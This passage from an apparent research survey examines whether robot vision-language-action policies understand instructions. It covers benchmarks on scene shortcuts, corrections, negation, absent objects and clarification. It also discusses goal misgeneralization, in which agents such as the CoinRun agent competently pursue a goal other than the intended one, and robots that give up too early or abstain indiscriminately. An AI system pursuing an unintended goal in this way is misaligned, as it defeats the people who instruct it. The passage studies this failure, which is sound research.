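Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that LIBERO fine-tuning is not always the cause. They measured attention from an object's name to the parts of the image. Attention weights determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. In PaliGemma, attention followed an object to its new position. In π0 and π0-FAST, it no longer did so after the developers' robot pretraining, before any LIBERO data. In π0.5, attention still followed the object after both stages, but the arm usually went to the old position. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve a model's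 link between word and object while adding a habit that overrides it.

The other main candidate explanation is that each training scene has only one task. The paper that reported the physical cup experiment tested this by varying the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks, while keeping 20 for the main one. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each, it succeeded in 8, and with two, in 22. Adding a little variety to a familiar scene seems to help a lot, although the extra demonstrations also gave the robot practice at the movements.

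Hou and Zhao got less encouraging results when they trained π0.5 on their own same-scene tasks. Training on one new task raised its success rate from about 4% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%, but success was only 4% when the mixture included all 40 original tasks. Training on 16 new tasks alone gave a success rate of 6.2%, lower than before training.

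The 6.2% result is weak evidence about language, although Hou and Zhao interpret these numbers as a fundamental limit of current VLAs. It comes from tasks the model had just been trained on, with about 150 demonstrations each. A model that can't repeat its training tasks has probably not been trained properly, and the researchers used a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, on a single consumer graphics card.

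*RoboFollow* is a better test of the one-task explanation. Guo and colleagues trained models on 75 tasks in only six starting scenes, which raises the scene entropy to 3.78 bits. Their intent score measures whether the policy pursues the right object, relation or waypoint at each stage, regardless of how well it moves. The table shows the score averaged over the benchmark's four families of scenes.

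| Test | π0.5 | π0 | π0.5 without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scenes and instructions | 92% | 94% | 15% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 56% | 43% | 8% |
| Trained words in new combinations | 39% | 27% | 14% |
| Swapped positions and new combinations | 36% | 30% | 12% |

When training includes several tasks per scene, the policies do depend on the instruction, and π0.5's score drops sharply without it. This confirms part of the one-task explanation. But the policies were still not good at new combinations of familiar words. In scenes where spatial relations such as "to the left of" identify the target, π0's intent score fell from 98% to 0% when the objects changed places. With only six starting scenes, a policy can apparently learn to associate each whole sentence with a movement.

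If so, training needs variety of two kinds: several tasks for each scene, so that the image doesn't reveal the task, and many scenes for each instruction, so that the words don't reveal the place. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built simulated training data with both. Each of their 7,000 demonstrations for a single arm has its own layout and its own set of distracting objects, with several plausible tasks in view. They measure a language following rate,

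L = S / (S + D)

where S is the rate at which the robot completes the instructed task and D is the rate at which it completes some other feasible task in the scene.

π0.5 reached a language following rate of 87.6% on trained tasks with new distracting objects and layouts. This is far better than its results on LIBERO-CF, although the two benchmarks use different measures and MESA's main test does not ask for new tasks. For objects from unseen categories, the rate was only 44.1% and the success rate 26.4%. Together these figures imply that the robot completed a wrong task in roughly a third of trials. More varied training may thus break the habit of following the scene without giving the robot a reliable grasp of new nouns.

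The tasks with unseen objects don't seem to be harder to carry out. In the two-armed version of the benchmark, Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that controlled the arms by calling software tools and had no training on the demonstrations. It succeeded in 41.2% of trials with familiar tasks and 52.4% with unseen categories, while π0.5 fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

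The picking study seems to contradict the case for variety. When Emukpere and colleagues scattered the five objects at random over the whole table, π0.5 grasped the right one in only 6% of trials, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations. But they trained only its action expert, which may have limited what the model could learn. The models also had trouble with the movement itself. SmolVLA, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, succeeded in only 15% of trials even when the table held a single object and it had no choice to make.

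Differences between models and their pretraining are the least tested explanation. The largest RT-2 is far bigger than the VLAs in these later studies, and it was co-fine-tuned on web data. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model of the same design but no robot pretraining. Their language following rates were almost equal, at 79.7% and 80.0% on trained tasks and 33.1% and 32.6% on unseen categories. Guo and colleagues tried stronger VLMs and added questions about images to the training, and neither closed the gap. But they ran these experiments on only 16 tasks, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained as broadly as RT-2.

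### Whether fine-tuned simulation models are representative

Most of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on LIBERO, a small simulated benchmark, and may not apply to more broadly trained robots. LIBERO rewards a policy for memorising scenes, so it may be unsurprising that policies trained on it do so. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that *π0.7* reports stronger instruction following with more varied data and more detailed prompts. Fang and colleagues also found signs of broader ability. On their physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with a Rubik's cube and 6 of 10 with a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data.

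The objection limits what LIBERO-CF and LangGap can show about VLAs in general, but their results are still relevant to a typical user, who adapts a released model to a particular robot and room with a modest number of demonstrations. Fang and colleagues argue that such a user expects the model to keep its general abilities. In their cube test, after only 20 demonstrations of the main task in that scene, four of the five failures came from the shortcut.

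The failures also occur outside LIBERO. In the orange juice test, Magma went for the wrong object even though the researchers had not fine-tuned it for INT-ACT. The confusing factor was a word that also named another object in view. MESA tests models in simulation, but its ranking broadly agrees with RoboArena's, which is based on real robots.

The most direct way to settle the objection would be to give one broadly trained model the same counterfactual instructions before and after fine-tuning. LIBERO-CF can't provide this comparison, because Fang and colleagues ran its simulated tests only on models already fine-tuned for LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues compare the stages of training, but they measure attention to the named object, not where the arm goes.

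## What the speaker meant and what the robot took the instruction to mean

A plastic dinosaur is neither an animal nor extinct. Taken literally, "pick up the extinct animal" asks for something that was not on the table, and the RT-2 robot should have kept its arm still. Picking up the dinosaur was right because the speaker wanted the toy that depicts an extinct animal. Three things can therefore come apart:

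- The literal content of an instruction is the set of outcomes that fit its words.
- The speaker's intent is the outcome the person wants, including what they left unsaid.
- The policy's interpretation is the outcome the policy steers towards when it receives the instruction, across the scenes it might face.

In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice argued that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to affect a listener through the listener's recognition of that intention. With a command, the intended effect is an action. The listener has to work out what the speaker wants done, using the words as evidence.

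Saul Kripke applied a similar distinction to names and descriptions in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but they are talking about Smith. Someone who asks a robot for "the plate" while looking at a shallow bowl makes the same kind of mistake, and a helpful listener would probably bring the bowl.

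When only toys are in view, "animal" may cover toy animals, so the dinosaur would fit the words. The robot would still have the same problem, because only the context shows which sense of "animal" applies.

### Objects, relations and standards

The simplest way for a robot to miss the speaker's intent is to act on the wrong object. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that changed the target object named in instructions from LIBERO's Object suite. Four models, including π0.5, still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, defaulting to the task they were trained on.

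A policy can also find the right objects but get the relation between them wrong. If Google's robot is told to "place apple on plate" and sets the apple down beside the plate, as in its demonstrations, it has treated "on" as "near". Success rates don't show how often this happens.

Other words, such as "correct" and "healthy", have no fixed standard. One instruction given to RT-2 was "put strawberry into the correct bowl", which might mean the bowl that already holds strawberries, the one for fruit, or the one the cook has set aside for dessert. "Pick a healthy drink" is also ambiguous, since a person avoiding sugar and a runner after a race might accept different drinks. Someone had to decide which drinks counted as healthy before anyone could score RT-2's trials.

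### Instructions about how to do a task

"Put the carrot on the plate" specifies a task. "Grasp the carrot by the green end" specifies how to carry it out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, call these What-level and How-level instructions. They express the value of an accurate How-level instruction as

I(A*; L_how | O, L_what) > 0

where A* is an action that accomplishes the task. The expression I(…) is the amount by which knowing L_how reduces uncertainty about A*, given the image O and the task L_what. A policy that uses this information should succeed more often with accurate advice, or at least no less often.

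The researchers tested five VLAs on four simulated WidowX tasks. π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T are general models, while InstructVLA and LangForce are designed to strengthen instruction following.

Their first test, offline correction, started from failed episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a VLM from Google, received a video and simulator log of each failure and wrote one or two sentences of advice, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could have executed all 50.

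The robot then repeated each failed episode from the same starting state. In a retry, it received the original instruction with only the random seed for the policy's sampling changed. In the other conditions, the researchers kept the seed and added one of three sentences to the instruction: the correction, a reversed correction with the opposite content, or a neutral request to follow the instruction and succeed. The table shows how many episodes succeeded the second time.

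| Model | Failed episodes | Correction | Reversed correction | Retry | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 17.3% | 11.3% | 36.1% | 31.6% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 13.0% | 18.3% | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 13.4% |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| LangForce | 84 | 6.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| All | 684 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 20.9% | 19.7% |

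Good advice recovered about half as many episodes as simply trying again, and it did not reliably beat the opposite advice for any of the five models. Prompt length can't explain the harm, because the neutral sentence did almost no harm overall. The seed can't explain it either, because corrections still recovered only 10.8% of episodes when they used the retry's seed. Words about movement evidently affected the arm, but mostly not in the way their meaning would suggest.

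The second test, online intervention, is closer to how a robot might receive advice in use. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, received camera frames every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success fell slightly, from 66.8% to 65.5%. When it gave an instruction for the next motion every time, average success fell to 52.2%, and each model lost between 12 and 17 points. This is weaker evidence than the offline test because, as the researchers acknowledge, some of the smaller VLM's advice may have been wrong.

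Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is pairing a whole episode with one sentence, and Xu and colleagues also blame this pairing. The sentence stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries the carrot, so a network may use language mainly to identify the task. The hypothesis fits the finding that some models treat an object's name as a label for a remembered place. Lack of attention to the advice seems a less likely cause. The ratio of attention on corrections to attention on the task instruction ranged from 0.41 to 1.03 across the five models, and even the models with the highest ratios made no clear use of what the corrections said.

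To test the hypothesis, the researchers kept the demonstrations and changed only the language paired with them. They divided 43,771 episodes into segments and had a language model write one sentence about the robot's movement in each segment, which produced 272,662 sentences. They then fine-tuned all five VLAs with these sentences added to the task instructions, and fine-tuned control models the same way with only the original instructions.

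| Average over the five models | Released models | Controls | With movement sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without advice | 66.8% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Change with advice after failures | −1.3 points | −1.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Change with constant advice | −14.6 points | −13.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Failures recovered by retry | 20.9% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by correction | 10.2% | 5.9% | 12.1% |
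| Failures recovered by reversed correction | 8.2% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Arm moved in the advised direction | 53.5% | 52.7% | 84.4% |

The last row compares the arm's path under a correction with its path under the reversed correction, so a policy that ignores the direction would score about 50%. Fine-tuning itself lowered success, so the controls are the fairest comparison. Compared with the controls, the new sentences had a large effect on whether the arm went left when told to. The new sentences also made constant advice much less harmful, but corrections still recovered no more episodes than retries did.

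The experiment supports the view that training sentences limit How-level instruction following, but it does not show which feature of those sentences matters. The new sentences change during an episode and also contain many more words about direction, and Park and colleagues did not vary these two features separately.

Ordinary benchmark tasks also measure this poorly, since a robot can often complete them without the advice. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, which has three tasks whose requirements appear only in the instruction. The robot has to grasp a carrot by a particular end, place a spoon on the far or near half of a towel, or approach a carrot from the side that an invisible barrier leaves open. In the grasping and placing tasks, a policy that ignored the extra words would comply in half of its successful episodes. The models trained on movement sentences did no better,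 complying in 35% and 44% of theirs. Few of the training sentences mention parts of objects or halves of a towel.

No model ever complied in the barrier task, but this is limited evidence of how the models interpreted the instruction. The barrier also blocked the direct route from the carrot to the plate, so a robot that took its usual path would fail whichever side was open.

### Negation

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, give the example "Give me a tool, except the knife", where a robot that misses the force of one word may hand someone a blade. They define the acceptable ways of carrying out a negated instruction lⁿ as

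{τ : G(τ, lⁿ) = 1 and C(τ, lⁿ) = 1}

where τ is everything the robot does in an episode, G is 1 if it completes the task, and C is 1 if it respects the exclusion.

A simulated benchmark pairs ordinary and negated instructions in the same scenes. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, π0.5 succeeded on 92.8% of the ordinary ones and 2.6% of the negated ones. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 229 of 250 ordinary trials and 31 of 250 negated ones.

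A robot that ignored the instruction entirely would score higher than this. In one scene, the instruction is "place any food except the chips on the plate", and the other foods are a hamburger and fries. A robot choosing at random among the three would avoid the chips two times in three. Since π0.5 could do the movements, the most likely explanation is that the word "chips" led it to reach for the chips and "except" had little effect. The success rate alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't record which food the robot took.

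Policies can learn to handle negated instructions. Li and colleagues added small layers to the VLM that shift its internal states for a negated instruction towards those for an instruction that names a permitted action, such as putting the fries on the plate. Without new demonstrations, π0.5 then succeeded with 88.5% of negated instructions in simulation and in 222 of 250 trials on the physical arm. However, the method adapts a policy to a chosen set of negated instructions, so high scores on that set don't show that the policy would handle "except" in an unfamiliar request.

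### Objects that are not there

Many instructions are based on a false assumption. *VLN-NF* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate buildings, cites a study in which people misremembered an item's location about once in seven trials. A home robot will therefore often get requests for things that are not where the speaker thinks they are.

When researchers removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, the policy tested in *LIBERO-PRO* still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also moved almost as usual when the instruction was "xxx".

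Jang and colleagues tested whether policies ever hold still. They gave six fine-tuned models various instructions in LIBERO's Goal scenes, always from the same 200 starting states. A robot counted as not starting if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed nothing. With an empty instruction, all six models started moving in every episode, and five of them completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The researchers also report that two versions of GR00T N1.7, when told to do impossible things with objects in the scene, completed some other task in 61% to 73% of episodes.

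Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) ran the broadest test of false presuppositions in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They wrote 1,413 altered versions of LIBERO instructions that were impossible to carry out as stated, and ran eight VLAs on each from five starting states. The table shows how often the robot completed the original task anyway. With valid instructions, the models completed it in about 90% of runs on average.

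| What is wrong with the instruction | Average of eight models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | 69.9% | 29.0% | 93.8% |
| It names an object that is absent | 64.3% | 32.0% | 79.0% |
| It assumes a false spatial relation | 51.0% | 12.1% | 79.4% |
| It asks for something physically impossible | 46.6% | 16.5% | 68.0% |

When an instruction names an absent object, a robot that completes the original task substitutes the familiar object for the one named. Sometimes this is what the speaker wants, as when a person says "plate" but means the bowl. But a helpful listener substitutes after considering what the speaker probably means. These policies behaved similarly when given contradictory and meaningless instructions, which suggests that they were repeating a trained task.

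A robot that fails to complete the original task may still have been attempting it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the altered one. Depending on the model, the arm still covered, on average, 59% to 74% of the distance it had previously moved towards the original object, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. They call this "Failed Persistence". A low success rate on impossible instructions could therefore come from either poor execution or caution.

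Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Hou and colleagues prompted models to check the premises and stop if they conflicted. OpenVLA then completed the original task 5.4 points less often when the premises conflicted, but its success with valid instructions fell by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, and it stopped none of their six models.

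They also tried two stronger measures, one of which was a gate that compares the policy's first planned movements with those it would produce for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. The gate worked in five of the six models when the input described no task. But a request for an absent object still describes a task, so it can produce a plan quite different from the one for an empty instruction, and the gate would then allow the arm to move.

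The other measure was to fine-tune GR00T N1.7 with 15% of the instructions replaced by empty, vague or random text, for which the correct action was to stay still. The resulting policies never completed a task when given such text, but the arm reliably stayed in place in only one of three training runs. The policies still started moving when given impossible instructions, which the new training examples did not include.

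Training models specifically to handle false premises looks more promising. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to detect false premises and reply in words. They report a 58.89% improvement in detection over baselines and a 27.89% increase in successful responses. But a robot that can decline an instruction may do so too soon. In *VLN-NF*, a navigation model given the option of answering "not found" sometimes gave up before it had searched properly.

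### Requests that call for a question

If three wooden blocks are on a table, "move the wooden block to the edge of the table" doesn't specify which one to move. A person might ask which block the speaker means. Most VLAs output only movements, so they can't ask, and they choose a block based on biases from their training.

The VLMs that plan for some robots can request clarification, but they usually plan an action instead. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested six of them on 6,069 instructions based on real robot images, each of which was ambiguous, impossible or otherwise defective. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification instead of planning an action. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%.

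Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the named object was missing and only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4's most common mistake, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible target without asking. In another 110 cases, it treated a preference as a visible property, for instance by choosing an object as the speaker's "favorite".

Some of these choices may have been reasonable. A speaker who doesn't mind which block is moved would find a question annoying, and the wording doesn't show whether the speaker minds. The robot has much more reason to ask when told "hand me my favorite drink", because the speaker plainly has one drink in mind and the image can't show which.

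### What the speaker leaves unsaid

Someone who tells a robot to move a cup of coffee next to the sink also wants the coffee to stay in the cup. In the notation Li and colleagues use for negation, this is a limit C on how the robot may do the task, but here the speaker doesn't state it. A success rule based on the words and the cup's final position would pass a robot that spilled half the coffee on the way.

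Demonstrations contain some information about such limits, because the people who record them generally act sensibly. A policy that copies careful movements will also move carefully in similar scenes, but little in its training links that care to what the speaker wants. The short labels that Brohan and colleagues used for RT-2 are the same whether a cup is full or empty. If all the recorded cups were empty, a steep tilt would have done no harm, and a policy could copy it.

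Behaviour cloning on recordings of successful episodes also never shows a policy that a spill is something to avoid. Jang and colleagues make a similar point about waiting, since each training input comes with a demonstrated action and some teams even delete the moments when the robot is still. Policies trained on short labels therefore learn what to do with a named object, but very little about when the speaker would rather they slowed down, stopped or asked.

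The pretrained VLM may already supply the rest of what the speaker meant. Web text often mentions spilled coffee and what tired people like to drink, and the RT-2 variant that writes a plan picked an energy drink for someone who was tired. Yeke and colleagues provide some support for this. When they added a policy on abstaining to the prompt, Gemini Robotics-ER's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. The models could apparently recognise most of the defects but did not act on them by default. However, every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%.

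The evidence is less favourable once a VLM has become a policy. In a test by Li and colleagues, a policy trained with APT, the method designed to preserve the VLM's knowledge, succeeded with only 8.2% of negated instructions. Li and colleagues also placed a separate VLM with 2 billion parameters in front of π0.5 to rewrite each instruction as a positive command. This raised success with negated instructions from 2.6% to 55.7%, so the separate VLM supplied part of what the policy lacked. But it also rewrote ordinary instructions badly enough to lower success with them from 92.8% to 71.6%.

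A larger VLM would probably rewrite instructions better. That would help most when what the speaker left unsaid determines which object to take, because the VLM can then name the object. It would help less with the coffee. The VLM might correctly infer that the cup has to stay level, but it would have to convey this in a How-level instruction, and the five VLAs that Park and colleagues tested did not use those reliably.

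## Whether success shows which goal the robot learned

When the RT-2 robot picked up the toy dinosaur, it did what the speaker wanted. It is natural to go further and conclude that the policy understood "extinct" and would choose correctly among other toys too. That conclusion rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The policy did what new instructions asked.
2. The best explanation is that it represents what those instructions mean.
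3. That representation drives its actions.
4. The policy will therefore pursue the instructed goal in other scenes.

Brohan and colleagues claim something close to the second step when they say RT-2 has "the ability to interpret commands not present in the robot training data". Each step can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right.

### Success without using the words

RT-2 succeeded in 109 of 190 trials, which is good evidence that it often did the tasks that new instructions described, although few trials tested any one word. These successes are weaker evidence that it understood the words if it could have succeeded without them.

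A robot can sometimes succeed without using its instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA given images but no instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. Judged by success alone, the two would appear to obey instructions about equally often. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a similar problem in scenes with a single object. Fine-tuning on actions encourages "almost unconditional grasping" in these scenes, so a correct grasp is almost no evidence that the robot understood which object the instruction named.

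RT-2's results with letters are stronger evidence. A policy that ignores the instruction can't reliably take the can to X when told X and to Y when told Y, so the words must have affected how the arm moved. It is less clear how much of their meaning did.

### Four explanations for one grasp

The toys on the table were a lion, a whale and a dinosaur. At least four rules would have led the policy to the dinosaur:

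- **Extinct:** take the animal whose kind has died out.
- **Dinosaur label:** take a dinosaur, because "extinct" and "dinosaur" often occur together in web text.
- **Non-mammal:** take the odd one out, since lions and whales are both mammals.
- **Easy grasp:** take whichever toy is easiest to grasp, regardless of the instruction.

If the dinosaur really was the easiest object to grasp, a policy that followed any of these rules perfectly would take it every time, while one that chose at random would take it one time in three. The grasp therefore favours each rule over random choice by 3 to 1, but favours no rule over another. If all five explanations start with a probability of 20%, the grasp lowers random choice to about 8% and raises each rule to about 23%. A thousand successes in the same scene would rule out random choice but leave the four rules equally probable.

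Other evidence can help show which goal the policy learned. RT-2's success with letters makes it unlikely that the policy always takes the easiest object. But it reveals little about whether the policy learned the meaning of "extinct" or only an association between the word and dinosaurs. A policy that learned only the association might not pick out a mammoth when asked for an extinct animal.

### Scenes that would separate the explanations

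To tell which rule the robot follows, a tester needs scenes in which the rules lead to different toys. The table rows after the first describe proposed tests, and their entries are predictions. The table assumes that the tester has picked toys so that the lion is the easiest to grasp in the mammoth scene, the pigeon in the next and the dodo in the one after that.

| Toys and instruction | Extinct | Dinosaur label | Non-mammal | Easy grasp |
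|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, whale, dinosaur: "pick up the extinct animal" | Dinosaur | Dinosaur | Dinosaur | Dinosaur |
| Mammoth, lion, lizard: same instruction | Mammoth | Lizard, as the most similar to a dinosaur | Lizard | Lion |
| Dodo, pigeon: same instruction | Dodo | No clear preference | No preference | Pigeon |
| Dinosaur, dodo: same instruction | Either | Dinosaur | No preference | Dodo |
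| Lion, whale, dinosaur: "pick up the animal that lives in the sea" | Whale | Whale | Dinosaur | Dinosaur |

The mammoth scene is the most useful. Suppose a policy takes the toy its rule predicts 80% of the time and each of the other two toys 10% of the time. Each grasp of the mammoth then favours the "extinct" rule over each of the other rules by 8 to 1. Two such grasps favour it by 64 to 1 if the trials are independent.

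A failure would be harder to interpret. A policy might encode that mammoths are extinct but misidentify the toy as an elephant, so the tester should first check that it can follow "pick up the mammoth". The scene with a dinosaur and a dodo is informative mainly if the robot often takes the dodo. Always taking the dinosaur would fit the label rule, but it would also fit a policy that classifies both animals as extinct and picks the more typical example, as a person might.

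Word association is also harder to rule out than the table suggests. Web text calls mammoths and dodos extinct too, so a policy that had learned many such associations would pass all of these tests. A tester could avoid the word "extinct" by asking for "the animal nobody alive today has ever seen". Success would suggest that the policy has learned more than a link between "extinct" and certain names. Failure would be less informative, because the request takes several steps of reasoning, which RT-2 does poorly.

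### Knowing which object and acting on it

Even a policy that represents the right object may not act on that information. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) tested this by keeping a familiar scene the same and naming a different object that was visible and within reach. In six scenes with a physical robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the named object almost perfectly from either model's internal states.

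This shows that information about the instruction can be present without controlling the arm. It is weaker evidence that the models understood the instruction, because the classifier used their internal states for the instruction's words, where the object's name had just entered the network. The classifier could recover the name from those states even if the models hadn't linked it to the object on the table.

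RT-2's successes are evidence that its representations of words, whatever they contain, often affect its actions. But these successes don't establish that the representations would override a habit from training when the two favor different actions.

### From tested scenes to other scenes

The last step of the argument is a prediction that researchers can test by changing the scene. Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in LIBERO's Goal scenes to six new positions each and left the old positions empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the named object.

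| Distance moved | Trials | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 cm | 40 | 100% | 42.5% | 5% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 40 | 55% | 0% | 2.5% |
| More than 30 cm | 100 | 24% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 often fails to reach for the named object when the objects are moved far, so a test with only short moves would wrongly suggest that it reaches for that object wherever it is. Emukpere and colleagues found a similar pattern in their picking study, where SmolVLA grasped the named object in 90% of trials when each object stayed within a small region, as in LIBERO, and in 2% when the objects could be anywhere on the table. The researchers retrained the model for each condition, so its failure also reflects how hard the wider placements were to learn.

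A user who only wants to know whether the robot will succeed tomorrow could predict that from its past success, without asking what the robot takes the instruction to mean. This is reasonable when tomorrow's scenes resemble those already tested. Knowing how the robot interprets the instruction was supposed to justify predictions about less similar scenes, because a policy that finds the named object by looking should also find it in a new place. These results show why we need separate evidence that a policy does find the object by looking.

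### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers had seen the same problem in simpler agents before RT-2. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

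Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue some reward R′ instead of the intended reward R. In CoinRun, R and R′ led to the same behaviour throughout training, so no one could tell from a perfect training score which one the agent had learned.

After the tests with new coin positions, R′ could still be either moving right or moving to the wall that stood behind the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. They also found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

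It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In another experiment by the same researchers, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Agents also kept preferences from one stage of training after a second stage with a different goal.

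All of these agents learned by reinforcement, whereas most VLAs learn by copying. The definition by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, covers both. It applies when a model meets three conditions in a new situation:

- It is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit that goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it could learn the task faster than it would from scratch, for instance with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. They don't require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

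One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems. Each problem had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour is consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, and so are all ten examples.

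### A wrong goal or an unread instruction

A VLA that puts the bowl on the plate when told to put it on the stove looks much like the agent in CoinRun. If every training scene has one task, "do what the instruction asks" and "do the usual task for this scene" lead to the same actions. The actions differ only when someone asks for something else, and then the robot often completes the usual task competently. Zhang and colleagues moved the target, much as the coin moves in CoinRun, although they call the result a shortcut, not goal misgeneralization.

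There is also evidence that some of these models can do the intended task. In the physical cup experiment, π0.5 improved greatly after only two demonstrations of each alternative task, which is the kind of quick learning Shah and colleagues have in mind. Zhang and colleagues raised π0.5's success with relocated objects in LIBERO's Object scenes from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training, by changing how strongly different effects of the instruction influenced the movement. The model must already have had the skills for the additional successes.

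The argument against calling this goal misgeneralization is that a VLA is supposed to get its goal from each instruction, whereas the CoinRun agent had a single goal to learn. If the instruction has no effect on what the robot does, the policy may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have failed to process the instruction.

Some of the behaviour also looks too rigid to count as pursuing a goal, as when the arm grasps at the missing salad dressing in *LIBERO-PRO*. Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents, which reach a goal from various starting points, from devices, which may only repeat a memorised sequence of actions. They would call it a capability failure if a policy got stuck when its starting position changed. Objects barely move in LIBERO, so success there is poor evidence that the arm would reach the old target from an unfamiliar position or around an obstacle.

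Whether the failure is better described as goal misgeneralization or as an unread instruction depends on the model. In the instruction shortcut, π0.5 and π0 did use the instruction, because its words usually determined which remembered place the arm went to. Their behavior can reasonably be described as goal misgeneralization, with "go to this object's usual place" as the learned goal. OpenVLA-OFT more likely left the instruction unread, because it kept going to the scene's usual target. The evidence that it could perform the alternative tasks is also weak. When Fang and colleagues amplified the instruction's effect on its actions, its success on counterfactual instructions rose from 0.4% to at most 2.1%.

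A policy can also use only part of an instruction. When Jiang and colleagues named another object in LIBERO's Object scenes, GR00T N1.7 almost always still went for the original target. Replacing the nouns with random ones lowered its success on the original task only from 98.5% to 94.4%, but replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one lowered it to 52.8%. The model evidently responds to something in the sentence, but hardly to the noun that identifies the target.

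The diagnosis matters to engineers because better motor skills won't correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetence in new situations capability misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether incompetence is the main cause of low scores by also measuring how well its agents achieve the suspected wrong goal in levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one. LIBERO-CF similarly counts completed old tasks.

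### Whether tests can ever settle a meaning

A philosopher might object that no set of tests could show that a robot has learned the meaning of "extinct". In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". The linguist can't find out which by pointing at the animal, because the two are always present together.

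Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), makes a related argument about addition. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. All of this person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

A robot's past choices could fit both "take the extinct animal" and "take the extinct animal unless the tablecloth is green". A test with a green tablecloth would rule out that exception, but other exceptions will always remain untested. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that anything in a person's behaviour or mind determines which rule they mean.

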